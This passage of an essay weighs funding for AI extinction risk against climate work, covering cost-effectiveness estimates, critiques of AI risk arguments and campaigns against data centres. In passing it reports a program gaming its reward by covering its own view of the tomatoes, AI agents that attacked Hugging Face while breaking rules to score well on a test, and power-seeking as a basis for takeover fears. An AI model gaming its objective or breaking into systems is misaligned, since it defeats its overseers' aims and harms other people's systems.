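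The answer also depends on whether to count the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct. If counting them makes extinction a thousand times worse, $10 million spent on climate work prevents the equivalent of about 8,000 deaths. The same amount spent on AI work prevents the equivalent of 800,000 in the third row, where AI has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction. AI's advantage grows from ninefold to about a hundredfold because the 80 million ordinary deaths from warming now hardly affect the result. But in the fourth row, where the danger from AI is harder to reduce, the two causes come out almost equal. Concern for future generations therefore favours AI over climate change only if AI work reduces the risk of extinction by more than climate work does.

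Even the cases that favour AI do not imply that all climate money should go to AI safety, because extra money usually achieves less as a field grows. Suppose that AI safety starts with $100 million a year and that the effect of each extra dollar halves whenever the total doubles. With a 0.1% chance of extinction, AI safety would keep its advantage over climate spending only until it received about $900 million a year. That is less than a tenth of what philanthropists gave to limit climate change in 2023.

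### Doubts about the probabilities

Opponents reply that probability estimates for AI should not be treated as equivalent to findings from climate science. Physicists have understood since the 19th century how carbon dioxide traps heat, and the predictions of climate models have mostly come true. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming measured since. Fourteen were consistent with it after the researchers adjusted for differences between assumed and actual emissions. AI researchers have no comparable record for predictions of catastrophe. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy concede that scientists can make climate measurements and predictions with more confidence.

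The philosopher David Thorstad criticises the reasoning behind the AI estimates. Many arguments for existential risk rely on "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals would all find power useful. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that this is not enough to show that AI is an existential risk. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Proponents must also show that many machines would seek power ruthlessly enough to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

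Researchers often cite simple programs that misunderstood their task. One, rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Thorstad doubts that such mistakes will grow into catastrophes as systems become more capable, because newer models understand instructions much better. He told GPT-4o, a model he describes as far from the best, to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

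An agent's good answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it will behave during a long task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 could presumably have explained why people should not break into other people's computers. But an agent that breaks rules to do well on a test is very different from one that would disempower humanity, so the attack does not refute Thorstad's main point.

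Thorstad wants a strong argument for a strong claim, while Price wants strong evidence before anyone dismisses a catastrophe. Both can be right if they are answering different questions. Weak arguments may justify research into a possible catastrophe without justifying a figure of 10% or a large transfer of money from a cause with better evidence.

Lower estimates of AI risk strengthen the case for other causes, as opponents say, but climate change may not benefit most. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that its top charities, which provide things like malaria nets, save a life for roughly $5,000, so $10 million would save about 2,000 people. In the example above, AI safety work achieves more than this if AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction, but less if the chance is 0.1%. Climate work achieves far less than the charities in every version that leaves out future generations. A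 donor who used these figures and stopped believing that AI risk is high would therefore have more reason to fund malaria nets than solar power.

### Does every priority cost something else?

Climate campaigners have also had to answer the claim that their cause diverts effort from other problems. After Gates's memo on climate priorities, Hausfather argued that Gates had set up a needless conflict, because the world could both cut emissions and reduce poverty, disease and hunger. The Breakthrough Institute's *Of Course Prioritizing Climate Change Means Deprioritizing Other Things* calls this magical thinking. The institute, an American research group that supports nuclear power and intensive farming, argues that money spent on reducing emissions cannot also go to public health.

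The institute gives three examples. The first is its own loss of a large grant from Breakthrough Energy, Gates's climate organisation, which is unconnected with the institute despite the similar name. The institute thinks Gates moved the money partly to replace American aid that the Trump administration had cancelled, and considers his decision fair. The second is a 2023 analysis by the charity CARE International, which found that rich countries took most of their public climate finance directly from development aid budgets. Third, the institute argues that Democrats chose climate over welfare in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which heavily subsidised clean energy but left out the child tax credit they had wanted.

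The aid budgets are the best of these examples, because they involve many governments and a direct transfer. The American law is less convincing. Senator Joe Manchin, whose vote the Democrats needed, opposed extending the child tax credit in its existing form, so dropping the climate subsidies would probably not have saved the credit.

The disagreement over whether there is a trade-off is partly about who is choosing. The world as a whole has the resources to cut emissions, fight malaria and study AI safety, as Hausfather's argument implies. But when a foundation board has $10 million left to give away, any money it gives to one of these causes is unavailable to the others. Most decisions that a particular donor, minister or committee has to make involve the same kind of trade-off.

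Whether AI safety takes money or time from climate work depends on how they would otherwise have been spent. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, also supports global health, farm animal welfare and pandemic protection, so a dollar it adds to AI safety is more likely to come from one of those causes than from climate work. For a foundation that has long funded climate work and now wants an AI programme, climate work could be the more likely source. Some of the money for AI safety is new to philanthropy, because it comes from people who became rich through technology and might otherwise have given nothing.

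Other resources are harder to increase than money. A parliamentary committee that spends a month on an AI bill can't spend the same month on a climate bill, and a physicist who moves into AI safety is no longer designing batteries. Electricity can also involve a direct trade-off. If a data centre buys all the power from an existing wind farm, the farm's previous customers may have to burn more gas, though this need not happen if the data centre pays for a new wind farm instead.

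### Campaigns against data centres

The two causes overlap most in opposition to data centres. *The Fight Against Data Centers Is Bringing Americans Together* (Kolhatkar, 2026) reports that three-quarters of Americans surveyed in August opposed data centres, compared with 42% a year earlier. The reasons include air pollution, water, jobs and electricity bills. *The data center backlash that’s uniting America* (Engelfried, 2026) describes how New York passed a statewide moratorium that June and finds the movement winning in both Democratic and Republican areas.

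Environmental groups have also opposed AI data centres. Greenpeace USA's *Tell Congress* petitions for a national moratorium on them. Common Dreams' *Coalition of 115 Groups Calls for Immediate Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reports that 115 groups asked in November for a halt to data centres on public lands, citing energy, water and unresolved legal and tribal concerns. *Fight back and ban construction of AI data centers*, a MoveOn petition by the campaign group Demand Progress, blames billionaires for "environmental catastrophe" and soaring utility bills.

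Progressive Secretary's *Tell Congress to pass the “Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act”* names Demand Progress and several other progressive organisations as campaigners for this proposed national law. None of the groups it names works mainly on extinction from AI. The campaigns therefore overlap more in what they would achieve than in who runs them. People who fear superintelligence can support a moratorium even if they have no interest in water or electricity bills, because companies need data centres to train more powerful models.

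The alliance also has limits, because policies that help one cause may do little for the other:

| Policy | Likely effect on the climate | Likely effect on AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Clean power for all new data centres | Lower emissions | Little, unless a shortage of clean power slows construction |
| A ban in one state | Small, since companies can build elsewhere | Small, for the same reason |
| A national moratorium | Slower growth in emissions, unless construction moves abroad | Slower progress by American companies, though foreign rivals could catch up |
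| Limits on training the most powerful models | Some savings, but other data centres could keep growing | Directly reduces the danger, if governments can enforce the limits |

A national moratorium is the policy most likely to unite climate groups and people who fear superintelligence, but it could also divide them. Slowing American companies would help their foreign competitors, which worries AI researchers who want the United States to stay ahead while it works on safety. Cheaper clean energy could also divide the two groups. If companies offered to run every new data centre on solar power and batteries, climate groups would have a good reason to drop their opposition, but people who fear superintelligence would not.
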